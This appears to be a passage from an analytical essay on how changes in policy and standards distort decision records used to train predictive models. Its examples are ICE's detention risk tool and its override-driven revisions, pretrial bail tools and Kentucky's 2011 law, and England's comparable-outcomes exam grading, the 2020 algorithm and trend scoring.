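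Models trained on the factual labels incorrectly predicted violations more often than models trained on direct judgments. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as randomly corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For comments, switching to direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

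Asking moderators about facts, then letting software apply the policy, could reverse the effect of a policy change. Suppose moderators removed 400 of 1,000 borderline posts under the old policy and would remove 300 under a more lenient one. If the software's labels differed from the moderators' judgments by 12 percentage points, as in the study, it would flag 420 posts under the new policy instead of 300. A model trained on these labels would remove more posts than moderators did under the stricter policy.

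Institutions can't always apply a new rule to recorded findings. The electricians' clerk can safely apply one to an old count of complaints, because a count leaves little room for judgment. But if the new rule refers to "serious" complaints, the clerk should ask board members to decide the old applications again under the full rule, much as pathologists re-examined old tissue samples.

The participants were online workers applying invented rules, so professional moderators may behave differently. Comments, the setting closest to moderation, showed one of the smaller differences. A platform can measure its own difference by giving the same few hundred posts to two randomly chosen groups of moderators. One group would say which features each post contains, and the other would say whether it breaks the current policy.

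## American detention tools: following officers' overrides, and keeping data from before a reform

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people for immigration violations, tested its detention tool by measuring how often its own staff rejected the tool's recommendations. It revised the tool partly to reduce those rejections. A platform can instead test a moderation model against its written policy.

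The Risk Classification Assessment recommends whether to detain someone during deportation proceedings. ICE piloted it in 2012, had introduced it nationwide by the end of January 2013, and was still using it in 2021. The law requires detention for some people, such as those with certain criminal convictions. For others, ICE can choose between detention, release on a bond of at least $1,500, and release without a bond. Federal regulations require a case-by-case judgment of whether the person is dangerous or likely to flee.

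### How the tool reaches a recommendation

Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed the scoring rules from documents they obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. An officer first records any special vulnerability, such as a serious illness or pregnancy, and the tool checks whether the law requires detention. The tool then adds up two scores. Criminal history, mostly from an FBI database, determines the risk to public safety. Facts such as a stable address, close family and earlier attempts to avoid deportation determine the flight risk, with points subtracted for ties to the community. Each score becomes a low, medium or high risk level, and the two levels together determine the recommendation. The first version worked like this for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain:

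| | Low risk to public safety (0–4 points) | Medium (5–11) | High (12 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flight risk (−5 or less) | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
| Medium (−4 to 1) | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
| High (2 or more) | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible |

The officer records whether they agree. A supervisor then makes the final decision and has to give a reason for departing from the recommendation.

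Officials chose the points and thresholds themselves, without machine learning. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the points and received no documents that showed any. But officials can also fit a tool to past decisions by hand. ICE's officials had a record of where supervisors disagreed with the tool, and they could change the points until supervisors disagreed less often. Past decisions then become the target, as in machine learning, whether or not they were good.

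### The revision of January 2014

In February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25% of the tool's recommendations. The largest cause was expedited removal, a fast procedure without a court hearing. The tool recommended detention with the possibility of bond for these cases, and supervisors changed the recommendation to detention without bond. ICE soon programmed the tool to recommend detention without bond for all of them.

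Drunk driving was the second largest cause of overrides. Supervisors rejected the tool's bond recommendation in about 30% of cases with such a charge or conviction. Some field offices detained all these people, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE had told supervisors that the tool did not replace local policy on bond, so part of the override rate came from differences between offices' policies. No single recommendation can match conflicting policies. If half the cases come from offices that always detain and half from offices that always set a bond, supervisors will override either recommendation half the time.

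In January 2014, ICE announced a larger revision. In a memo to field offices, it said the changes would bring the tool closer to "the actual Detain/Release decisions" of its users, and that supervisors would need to override it less often. The revision lowered the maximum score for a low public safety risk from 4 points to 3 and raised the points for recent drug possession, except marijuana, from 2 to 4. Someone with two recent traffic offences, at 2 points each, was rated a low risk in 2013 but a medium risk in 2014.

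The revision made the tool more lenient for some people and stricter for others. It halved the points for petty larceny and gave more credit for community ties. Suppose a woman with no criminal record has lived with her family at the same address for a year, and nothing else affects her flight score. In 2013 she scored −2 for flight, a medium risk, and the tool left the decision to a supervisor. In 2014 she scored −6, a low risk, and the tool recommended release. But the tool no longer recommended bond for people with a high public safety risk and a medium or high flight risk.

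Evans and Koulish point out that ICE based the stricter scores on supervisors' decisions. ICE had no evidence that people the tool rated low-risk had committed new crimes after release. Supervisors might have known something relevant that the tool left out, but an override rate cannot show whether they did. Finding out would require tracking people after release and counting their arrests and missed hearings.

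Some of the drop in overrides was also automatic. A supervisor who detains someone against a release recommendation has overridden the tool. If the tool instead leaves the decision to the supervisor, detaining the same person isn't an override and needs no explanation. Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 people out of 1,000, and supervisors detain 60 of those 100, which adds 6 percentage points to the override rate. If officials change all 100 recommendations to "supervisor decides", the 6 points disappear, even if supervisors detain the same 60 people. An agency that reports an override rate should therefore also report how many cases had no recommendation. In New York, the tool left 23% of decisions to supervisors in 2013 and 25% in 2014.

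### What else moves an override rate

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, during which ICE used 19 versions of the tool. In an early version, officers disagreed with about a third of recommendations for people rated a low security risk and about a fifth of those for people rated a high risk. In the version used in 2016, disagreement had fallen to about a fifth for the low-risk group and under 2% for the high-risk group.

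Koulish and Calvo attribute much of the decline to the revisions. But officers' disagreement also fell from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the 2012 election, when the version of the tool didn't change. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers were getting used to the tool. An agency that had revised the tool that year could easily have credited the revision with the whole drop.

Officers' rate of disagreement also rose without any change to the tool, from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. On September 26, 2016, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. In the surrounding six weeks, officers disagreed with 26% of recommendations for people rated a low security risk. On the two days after the endorsement, they disagreed with 43.5% and then 53.1% of these recommendations.

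These daily figures suggest that politics affected officers' decisions, but Koulish and Calvo's claim of "conclusive evidence" is too strong. Using a statistical model, they estimated the endorsement's effect at 4.6 percentage points, with a margin of error almost as large. They also treat any difference between low-risk and high-risk cases that their variables can't explain as officers' "punitive bias". That difference could include facts that the officers knew but the data left out, like the telephone references in the electricians' files. The mix of cases also changed before the election, with more people rated a high flight risk but a low security risk.

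### The end of bond and release recommendations

The next major revision, in February 2015, followed President Obama's new enforcement priorities. People who had entered the country without authorisation after January 1, 2014 now received 14 points for flight risk, though 9 were enough for a high rating. The tool gave this entry date, which came from enforcement policy, more weight than any other factor. It no longer counted a history of fleeing after a deportation order, which is some of the most direct evidence of flight risk.

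The revision also ended all bond recommendations. The tool still recommended release, but only for people with low risk on both scales. In June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed the release recommendation as well.

*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) tracks these changes in ICE's New York office, using 33,413 cases from 2013 to 2019 that the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained from ICE through a freedom-of-information request. Koulish and Evans openly criticize the agency, calling its policy cruel and unlawful, and Evans directs an immigrant rights clinic. Because the counts come from ICE's own database, their views matter more to their explanation of the numbers than to the numbers themselves.

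Supervisors in New York set a bond for 1,112 people in 2013, 559 in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. The table shows how often they chose detention without bond for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain.

| Year | Low risk on both scales | High risk on both scales |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 44% | 76% |
| 2014 | 35% | 84% |
| 2015 | 76% | 100% |
| 2016 | 61% | 100% |
| 2017 | 86% | 99% |
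| 2018 | 96% | 99% |

After the revision of January 2014, the gap between the two groups widened from 32 points to 49, as the tool's risk levels now matched supervisors' decisions better. Officials had redrawn the levels to match those decisions, so the wider gap is little evidence that the levels had become better at measuring danger or flight risk.

By 2018 the gap was under 3 points, and a person's risk level made almost no difference. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) reports the same for its wider data, in which ICE detained nearly everyone without bond by 2019.

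The people in each group also changed from year to year. From 2015 on, anyone who had entered without authorisation after the start of 2014 found it very hard to get a low flight rating. After Trump took office, ICE began arresting people without regard to the earlier priorities, which brought in many more with low ratings. Neither change would obviously justify detaining almost everyone with the lowest ratings, but the table alone can't show how much of the rise came from supervisors applying a stricter standard to similar people.

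### When the override rate becomes the goal

In New York, the override rate for people rated a low risk to public safety rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. It dropped quickly in June, when the tool stopped recommending release.

The rise was a useful signal because the tool had not changed since 2015, so either the officers' standard had changed or they were seeing different cases. Both were plausible, since in February 2017 the Secretary of Homeland Security had instructed officers to treat all immigration violations alike, and officers had begun arresting more low-risk people.

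ICE has said it judges the tool by how often officers override it. Koulish and Evans argue that this gave the tool's designers a reason to satisfy the supervisors. A change that brings the tool closer to supervisors' decisions counts as an improvement by this measure, even if it makes the tool worse at measuring danger and flight risk.

Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 low-risk people a month. In February, supervisors detain 15 of them, and in May they detain 40. Officials then change the recommendation to detention for all 100, and supervisors release 5.

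| | Recommendation | Detained | Released | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Release | 15 | 85 | 15% |
| May | Release | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| After the revision | Detain | 95 | 5 | 5% |

Releases had fallen from 85 to 5, but anyone who looked only at the override rate would conclude that the problem in May had been solved and that the tool was working better than in February. Error-based drift detectors have the same weakness, because once engineers retrain the model on the new decisions, the errors fall and the alarm stops, regardless of what set it off.

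Koulish and Evans say that officers "trained" the algorithm through their overrides. The evidence for this is strong for the January 2014 revision, because ICE listed fewer overrides as an expected result in its memo. It is weaker for the June 2017 revision, where the order of events fits their claim but the new administration's instructions could have caused both the overrides and the revision. In that case, ICE might have removed the release recommendation even if no officer had overridden it.

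An agency can keep the alarm working by freezing a copy of the old tool and running it in the background. In the example, the frozen copy would still recommend release for all 100 people, and its override rate would rise to 95% after the revision. This is easy with a points system, as long as officers keep recording the facts the old tool uses. For example, the 2015 revision dropped work permits and legal representation from the score. If officers then stopped asking about them, nobody could calculate the old score for a new case.

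A measure of disagreement that does not depend on the same staff also helps. People in discretionary detention can ask an immigration judge to reconsider, and judges had denied bond in about 54% of such hearings since 2001. A rise in the share of ICE's decisions that judges reversed could have been a sign that its officers were becoming too strict. This measure has gaps, because many people have no lawyer and never ask for a hearing. Judges, detainees and detainees' lawyers also didn't see the tool's risk ratings, so they couldn't point out errors in them.

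### What happened after June 5, 2017

Releases in New York fell after the tool changed, but officers might have released fewer people anyway. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, tried to isolate the software's effect by comparing decisions shortly before and after June 5, 2017, when the new version came into use. This method is called *regression discontinuity in time*. A new president's policies or a gradual change in arrests should move the release rate over weeks or months, so a sudden shift on June 5 is probably due to the software.

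Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The new version stopped recommending release, left two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, and recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes to the flight-risk scores. The design also can't rule out effects of anything else that happened on the same day, such as an instruction to officers that accompanied the new version.

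Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Even so, releases fell by about half when the tool stopped recommending release and most referrals to supervisors ended.

The 40% override rate in New York is consistent with the higher national figure because Koulish and Evans counted everyone with a low public safety rating, including some for whom the tool did not recommend release. Among New Yorkers rated low on both scales, the only group for which the tool still recommended release in 2016, supervisors detained 61% without bond that year.

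After the change, officers rejected detention recommendations slightly more often. Supervisors countered this by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release. A second human review can therefore make a tool's recommendation harder to override, even though both the officer and the supervisor are free to disagree with it.

Judges in criminal courts behave differently from ICE officers. In one study Hausman cites, judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. Hausman knows of no setting other than ICE in which decision-makers almost never rejected a recommendation to detain, and suggests that judges might differ because they are independent, while ICE officers answer to supervisors.

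### Learning from decisions that a tool has shaped

A new model trained on ICE's decisions would learn a standard that came partly from the old tool. If Hausman's estimate is right, about 50 of every 1,000 people were detained under the tool's later version but would have been released under the earlier one. In the record, these 50 look the same as people whom officers would have detained under either version, so a model trained on it would recommend detention for people like the 50. If officers followed that recommendation, the next model trained on their decisions would learn it too.

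Measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem. In New York in 2018, 3,243 of 3,295 decisions were to detain without bond, so a program that always predicted that outcome would have been right 98% of the time.

The tool's risk levels are also unreliable as inputs because, like cancer grades from different editions of a grading system, their meaning changed over time. The tool rated someone with two recent traffic offences a low risk to public safety in 2013, medium in 2014, and low again from February 2015, when most traffic offences stopped counting. A model trained on the levels from all three years would treat people with the same record differently. An engineer should use the recorded offences instead.

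ICE's database stores the version of the tool with each case, so an engineer can train a separate model for each version or compare decisions on similar people under two versions. But the version number doesn't show what an officer would have decided without a recommendation. To learn that, the agency could ask officers to record their own decision in a random sample of cases before they see the tool's recommendation. If officers choose release for 20% of low-risk people before seeing it and 5% afterwards, the tool probably accounts for most of the difference. However, officers who have used the tool for years may have absorbed its standard, so even their first decisions may not be completely independent of it.

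### Bail tools and "zombie predictions"

Many American criminal courts use risk tools to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Developers usually build these tools to predict outcomes, such as whether released defendants will miss a court date or be arrested again. This avoids one problem with the ICE tool, because the tools aren't trained directly to match judges' severity. But the probability of these outcomes for defendants with the same recorded characteristics, P(y|x), can also change over time.

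In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson (2018) call predictions based on data from before a reform "zombie predictions." Courts that adopt a risk tool often introduce other changes at the same time, such as text messages that remind defendants of their court dates. If the reminders work, fewer people miss court, and a tool trained on older cases overestimates the risk that they will.

Suppose that before the reminders began, 10% of defendants with a low score missed a court date, 20% of those with a medium score, and 30% of those with a high score. The reminders then cut each rate by three-tenths, to 7%, 14% and 21%. If the court releases people without conditions when their risk is below 15%, medium-score defendants now qualify. But the tool still puts their risk at 20%, so the court continues to detain them or impose conditions.

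Developers could easily overlook this error, because they often test such a tool by how well it ranks people, for example by how often someone who missed court had a higher score than someone who appeared. In this example the ranking is as good as before, because the order of the three groups is the same and the gaps between them have shrunk in proportion. To find the error, developers have to compare the predicted rates with the actual ones.

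A reform can also make old predictions too low. Suppose judges used to release medium-score defendants only if they had a steady job, which nobody recorded. Those defendants missed court 20% of the time, and similar people without a steady job would have missed it 36% of the time. After the reform, judges release equal numbers of each group, so the missed-court rate would be 28% without reminders. Reminders that cut this rate by three-tenths bring it down to 19.6%, almost exactly the 20% that the old tool predicts. Koepke and Robinson's argument is convincing for a reform that only lowers risk, but many bail reforms also change who gets released.

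### Kentucky's judges after the 2011 law

Even an accurate tool has little effect if judges stop following it. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the law's effects using more than a million criminal cases.

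Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. Both changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and arrests before trial also increased, though some increase is expected when more defendants are free.

A model trained only on Kentucky's bail decisions from the first months after the 2011 law would have learned a leniency that didn't last, so discarding the older records at that point would have been a mistake. Labelling every later case "after the 2011 law" would have hidden the return to old habits.

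The contrast with ICE fits Hausman's suggestion about independence, but the two changes also differed in direction. Kentucky's law called for judges to release more people, while the new version of ICE's tool recommended that officers detain more. Officials may be blamed if someone they release later commits a crime, but few people notice an unnecessary detention, so officials might follow a stricter tool more readily than a more lenient one, whether or not they are independent. Hausman also cites Albright's finding that changed recommendations had large effects in criminal bail decisions, so Kentucky's fading response may not be typical.

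### What regular revalidation can fix

Supporters of risk tools do not have to defend every tool in use. Dalakian, in *Open the Jail Cell Doors, HAL*, argues for a "guarded embrace" of risk tools as part of bail reform. Hausman notes evidence that algorithms can predict missed court dates and new crimes better than judges do. A supporter could also read Stevenson's results as a failure to follow the tool. Judges without a tool also rely on experience from before a reform, and their memory, unlike a tool, cannot be recalibrated.

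The usual answer to outdated predictions is *revalidation*, in which developers regularly compare a tool's predictions with recent local outcomes and correct them. Koepke and Robinson think courts that use such tools should, at a minimum, revalidate them by collecting recent local data and updating their models continuously. However, they think reformers would do better to concentrate on other measures.

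In the example with reminders, revalidation would work well for a large court. Among 500 released defendants with a medium score, the old tool predicts 100 missed court dates, and the court would see about 70. If the true rate were still 20%, a result that low would occur less than one time in 1,000. A small court with 50 such defendants would expect 10 missed dates and see about 7, but a result that low would occur about a fifth of the time even if the rate were still 20%. To get enough data, the small court would have to wait several years or combine its records with those of similar courts.

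Revalidation also requires courts or agencies to release enough people at each risk level. In 2018 ICE's New York office rated 164 people low on both scales and detained 158 of them without bond. That left six people whose behaviour after release could show whether the low rating was accurate. Even if none of the six missed a hearing, the group's true rate of missed hearings could still be as high as 39%. Immigration judges later release some of the people ICE detains, and those people's attendance at hearings could add evidence. But judges choose whom to release, so the people they release may be less likely to miss a hearing than those who stay detained would be.

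## School examinations in England: holding a standard still on purpose

ICE revised its detention tool repeatedly, partly to match its officers' decisions. Ofqual, which regulates school examinations in England, tries to keep its standard the same, so that a grade requires work of the same quality every year.

Pupils in England usually take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18. GCSE grades run from 9 (the highest) to 1, and A-level grades from A* to E. Universities and employers often compare applicants who took their exams in different years. If exam boards graded more generously each year, an older applicant with a B might have done better work than a younger one with an A.

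The boards write new papers every year, and some are harder than others, so they can't hold the standard still by fixing the mark needed for an A. Examiners can compare scripts from different years, but Ofqual's *Maintaining standards in summer 2019* explains why they find it hard to choose between two adjacent marks. Pupils' work tends to look better on an easier paper, and two pupils can reach the same total in very different ways.

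### How comparable outcomes works

The boards therefore use a method called *comparable outcomes*. According to Ofqual's *Some thoughts on comparable outcomes* (2016), results should be stable if pupils' ability stays the same and nothing else affects their performance. The boards measure ability by earlier results, using GCSEs for A-level pupils and tests from the end of primary school for GCSE pupils.

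Suppose an exam board sorts its A-level pupils into three groups by their GCSE results. It looks up what share of each group got an A or A* in a *reference year*, then applies those shares to this year's pupils.

| GCSE results | Got A or A* in the reference year | Pupils, reference year | Pupils, this year | Predicted A or A*, this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| Middle | 20% | 400 | 400 | 80 |
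| Low | 5% | 300 | 200 | 10 |
| Total | 24.5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 290 |

This year's pupils have better GCSE results, so the prediction rises from 24.5% to 29%. After marking the papers, the board finds that 272 pupils scored at least 72, 291 scored at least 71 and 313 scored at least 70. A boundary of 71 comes closest to the prediction. If the boundary was 75 in the reference year, the board concludes that this year's paper was harder.

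Examiners then read scripts near the suggested boundary and can recommend a different one. Results can differ from the prediction, and Ofqual's *Levelling the playing field* (2017) describes tolerances of 1, 2 or 3% around it, with the smallest for the largest entries. But a board that thinks the quality of work at the predicted boundary has changed needs compelling evidence, according to Ofqual's *Reviewing GCSE, AS, A level and level 3 project outcome data* (2026).

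### Improvement that the method can hide

The prediction assumes that pupils with the same GCSE results do equally good work each year. Suppose teaching has improved, and 330 of the 1,000 pupils now reach the old standard for an A, a mark of 71 on this paper. The prediction is still 290, so the board sets the boundary at 73, the mark that 290 pupils reach, and attributes the higher marks to an easier paper. The 40 pupils who scored 71 or 72 get a B for work that would have earned an A in the reference year. If teaching had got worse, the board would have lowered the boundary, and the grades would not have shown the decline.

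Ofqual wants to hold P(grade | quality of work) still, but the comparable outcomes method holds P(grade | earlier results) still. These are equivalent only if earlier results predict the quality of pupils' work as well as they used to. Examiners might notice an improvement when they read the scripts, but they find small differences in marks hardest to judge. Pearson's *Comparable Outcomes*, an exam board's guide for schools, acknowledges that boards have limited evidence of genuine improvement in teaching and learning, and points to a separate test as a way to get more evidence.

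### The National Reference Test

That test is the National Reference Test, which the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) has given every year since 2017 to a sample of pupils a few months before their GCSEs. In *National Reference Test results digest 2026*, Burge and Benson (2026) report that 6,757 pupils took the English test in 2026 and 6,899 took the maths test, at about 350 schools for each subject. NFER uses eight booklets per subject and puts each question in two of them. It also repeats questions from year to year, so it can place pupils from all ten years on one scale.

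The scale starts from the 2017 GCSE results, when 19.9% of pupils got grade 7 or above in maths. NFER found the level of ability that 19.9% of pupils exceeded that year. For each later year, it estimates the share who exceed the same level. This share can rise even if the boards don't increase the number of 7s they award.

| Year | Maths, grade 7 or above | English, grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|
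| 2017 | 19.9% | 69.9% |
| 2018 | 21.6% | 69.3% |
| 2019 | 22.6% | 66.0% |
| 2020 | 24.4% | 68.3% |
| 2021 | 21.9% | 67.6% |
| 2022 | 21.2% | 65.8% |
| 2023 | 20.0% | 66.1% |
| 2024 | 22.3% | 65.1% |
| 2025 | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| 2026 | 23.9% | 66.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 1 to 2 points. Ofqual concluded in its *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) that maths had genuinely improved at grade 7 and probably across the upper grades. It required the boards to take this into account, which made the boundaries for grades 5 to 9 lower than they would otherwise have been. The share of 16-year-olds with a grade 7 or above in GCSE maths rose by 0.8 percentage points, according to Ofqual's *GCSE, level 1 and 2 results 2026 at a glance* (2026).

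Ofqual made no adjustment in 2019, 2024 or 2025, although the maths results were significantly above 2017 in all three years. In 2019 it suspected the baseline was too low, because performance usually dips when a qualification is new and then recovers. In 2024 and 2025 it wanted more evidence that the improvement would last. If the improvement was real, some pupils in those two years got lower grades than their work deserved.

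The evidence for a lasting improvement is still weaker than Ofqual suggests. Ofqual expects that schools had adjusted to the new GCSE by 2019. The maths figure has risen by only 1.3 points since then, which is within the margin of error of about 1.8 points implied by the published intervals. The figure was also back at its 2017 level in 2023.

In English, the share at grade 4 has been 3 to 5 points below the 2017 level every year since 2022. Ofqual nevertheless found no clear and sustained trend, and did not change the English grade boundaries. The English figure is almost the same as in 2019, which supports that decision. But maths, which has improved since 2017, has not clearly improved since 2019. A critic could therefore argue that Ofqual accepted weaker evidence for a rise in maths than for a fall in English, although one of its principles is to treat rises and falls alike.

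Pupils may also make less effort because the test doesn't count towards their grades. Those who took it in 2026 reported trying less hard than those in 2017. Ofqual estimates that lower effort explains part of the decline in English, but it can't explain an improvement in maths.

### The grading algorithm of 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have got and to rank the pupils in each subject. The estimates were generous. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that using them would have raised the share of A* grades at A level from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

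Schools also differed in how generously they estimated grades, so accepting every estimate would have disadvantaged pupils with strict teachers. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades. Its algorithm, the Direct Centre Performance model, combined the rankings with each school's past grades and the earlier results of its current and former pupils.

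The algorithm first pooled a school's recent grades in a subject. Ofqual's example is a school with 89 results from 2017 to 2019. The table applies that school's past grade shares to a class of 30 in 2020, rounding the number of pupils at or above each grade.

| Grade | Results, 2017–2019 | Class of 30 in 2020 | Position in the teacher's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6 | 2 | 1–2 |
| A | 11 | 4 | 3–6 |
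| B | 21 | 7 | 7–13 |
| C | 28 | 9 | 14–22 |
| D | 13 | 5 | 23–27 |
| E | 6 | 2 | 28–29 |
| U (fail) | 4 | 1 | 30 |

The second step adjusted these shares if the new pupils had better or worse GCSE results than earlier ones. If national data implied that the new class's share of grades at A or above would be 4 percentage points higher, the school's predicted share would rise from 19.1% to 23.1%, or from six pupils to seven.

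The boards then used the ranking to assign grades. Without the adjustment, the seventh pupil would get a B even if the teacher had predicted an A, and the last pupil would fail even if the teacher expected the whole class to pass.

The algorithm ignored trends in a school's results. Ofqual defended this choice with data showing that such trends rarely last. Only 0.8% of schools improved their GCSE results by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016.

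As an exception, the algorithm gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting current and past pupils. Ofqual explained that no statistical model can reliably predict results for very small groups. But teachers' grades were generous, so a pupil in a class of four could get a higher grade than a similar pupil in a class of 30.

The algorithm lowered about 39% of the A-level grades teachers had given. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. Ofqual had also tested the algorithm on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of its predictions were within one grade of the actual result. This test excluded schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject.

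"Within one grade" is an easy target. At Ofqual's example school, giving every pupil a C would have put 70% of them within one grade. The test also assumed that the rankings were correct, so it could not measure the effect of teachers' ranking errors.

On August 17, 2020, after A-level pupils had received their results, officials abandoned the algorithm in favour of teachers' grades. Ofqual later acknowledged in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades* that the process "did not command public confidence". Pupils kept the calculated grade if it was higher (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about 27.6% under the algorithm to 38.1%. For roughly one result in ten, the algorithm had therefore replaced a teacher's A or A* with a B or lower.

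### A national standard and a school's past results

The government had asked Ofqual to maintain standards and keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years. Ofqual did this by predicting a distribution for each school. But the national share of A* grades can stay the same while results at individual schools change a great deal, and an exceptional pupil needs their school's results to be able to change.

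Suppose a school enters 20 pupils a year for A-level chemistry, and none has got an A* in the past three years. This year one pupil is exceptional and, judging by GCSE results, has a 40% chance of an A*. The other 19 are like earlier pupils. The adjustment for GCSE results raises the class's predicted share of A* grades from 0% to 2%, which is 0.4 of a pupil and rounds to none. The best pupil therefore has no chance of an A*, even if the teacher ranks them first.

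Suppose there are 100 such schools, and each year ten of them, chosen by chance, have a pupil who earns an A*. Keeping the national standard means awarding about ten A*s. But about seven of the ten pupils will be at schools without an A* in the previous three years (0.9³ = 73%). An algorithm that relies on school history could give all ten A*s to pupils at schools with better records. The national total would be right, but most of the pupils who had earned an A* would not get one.

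Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* notes that before A-level results came out, extremely able pupils at schools with more average intakes drew the most interest. The week before, Ofqual had conceded in *Fairness in awarding* (2020) that no statistical model could determine how an individual pupil would have performed on the day.

The comparable outcomes approach doesn't have this problem in a normal year. The boards use predictions only to set a grade boundary for everyone who takes the exam, and a pupil who scores above the A* boundary gets an A*, whatever the school's past results. In 2020 nobody sat the exams, so the algorithm had no direct evidence of each pupil's work and used the school's record instead. A licensing model that used an applicant's training college as an input could similarly underrate a strong applicant from a weak college.

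### Returning to the 2019 level in steps

In 2021 teachers set the grades again, this time without an algorithm. They assessed pupils only on the material they had taught, and exam boards checked samples of the work. Grades rose further, and Ofqual then brought them down over two years:

| Year | A-level grades at A or above, England | How grades were set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 25.2% | Exams |
| 2020 | 38.1% | The higher of the teacher's and the calculated grade |
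| 2021 | 44.3% | Teachers |
| 2022 | 35.9% | Exams, with lenient boundaries |
| 2023 | 26.5% | Exams, with some protection for pupils |
| 2024 | 27.6% | Exams, following the 2023 standard |
| 2025 | 28.2% | Exams, normal grading |
| 2026 | 28.3% | Exams, normal grading |

A result just inside the top 30% nationally would have been an A from 2020 to 2022 but a B in the other years. A university that trains an admissions model on these grades therefore needs to record each grade's year, or use the pupil's rank within that year.

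Ofqual's *Guide to AS and A level results for England, 2021* (2021) suggests that teachers may have given pupils some benefit of the doubt. The National Reference Test offers some support for this at GCSE. Between 2020 and 2021, the share of pupils at the level of a grade 7 in maths fell from 24.4% to 21.9%. Yet Ofqual's *A level outcomes in England* reports that GCSE grades in both years were higher than before the pandemic. Better work therefore probably doesn't explain the higher grades, at least in maths.

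For 2022, Ofqual aimed to set grades about midway between those of 2019 and 2021. The exact midpoint for the share of grades at A or above was 34.8%, and the actual share was 35.9%. In Ofqual's *Guide to AS and A level results in England, summer 2022* (2022), Chief Regulator Jo Saxton argued that returning to the 2019 standard in one step would have been wrong, given the disruption pupils had faced. The drawback of moving in steps was that pupils in neighbouring years needed different standards of work for the same grade.

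Ofqual's *Guide to AS and A level results for England, summer 2023* (2023) describes the second step as a return to pre-pandemic grading with protection. Ofqual's *Exam results 2023* (2023) explains that a typical pupil who would have got a B in geography before the pandemic would be just as likely to get one in 2023, even if their work was a little weaker. Ofqual had therefore brought the distribution of grades close to its 2019 level, but not the quality of work required for each grade.

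Ofqual's *Guide to AS and A level results for England, summer 2024* (2024) reports that the exam boards carried the 2023 standard forward in 2024. After that, any rise in grades was supposed to reflect better work. Ofqual's *A level and level 3 results 2026 at a glance* (2026) attributes the small rise in 2026 largely to a slightly stronger group of maths pupils. That may be right, but the share of grades at A or above is now 3.1 percentage points higher than in 2019. The National Reference Test can't be used to check the explanation, because it covers only English and maths at 16.

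Using 2023 as the reference year creates another difficulty. Ofqual's *Summer 2026 data exchange procedures in England* (2026) bases the predictions for A-level maths on how pupils with given GCSE results from 2021 did at A level in 2023. Teachers had set those GCSE grades generously. Most A-level pupils in 2026 had taken their GCSEs in 2024, under normal grading. If the boards treated a 7 from 2021 as equivalent to a 7 from 2024, they would underestimate the 2026 pupils and set the boundaries too high. Comparing pupils by their rank within their own GCSE year would avoid this error.

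### Scoring old scripts again

Repeating questions, as the National Reference Test does, doesn't guarantee that markers apply the same standard to the answers. Burge and Benson report that two English reading questions gave unexpected results in 2026 compared with earlier years. The marking standard had changed for one, and recent news may have influenced answers to the other. NFER used neither question to link 2026 with earlier years.

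Testing organisations can measure changes in marking by mixing old scripts, as anchor cases, into current markers' work. This is called *trend scoring*. Suppose 300 essays from 2024 averaged 14.0 marks out of 25, and this year's markers give the same essays an average of 13.4. This year's markers are stricter by 0.6 marks. If this year's pupils average 13.7, adding 0.6 gives 14.3 by the 2024 standard, so their work is slightly better than in 2024 even though their raw average is lower.

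The number of old scripts matters because even careful markers disagree about individual essays. If the differences between the two marks typically vary by about 3 marks, 300 essays give a margin of error of about 0.3 marks. With 30 essays, the margin is about 1.1 marks, which is too large to detect a shift of 0.6 marks.

This check is also useful for automated essay scoring, in which developers train a model to predict the mark a human would give. If markers have become stricter, a model trained on their new marks will learn the stricter standard. By having markers score old scripts again, developers can detect the change and retrain the markers or correct the marks before adding them to the training data.

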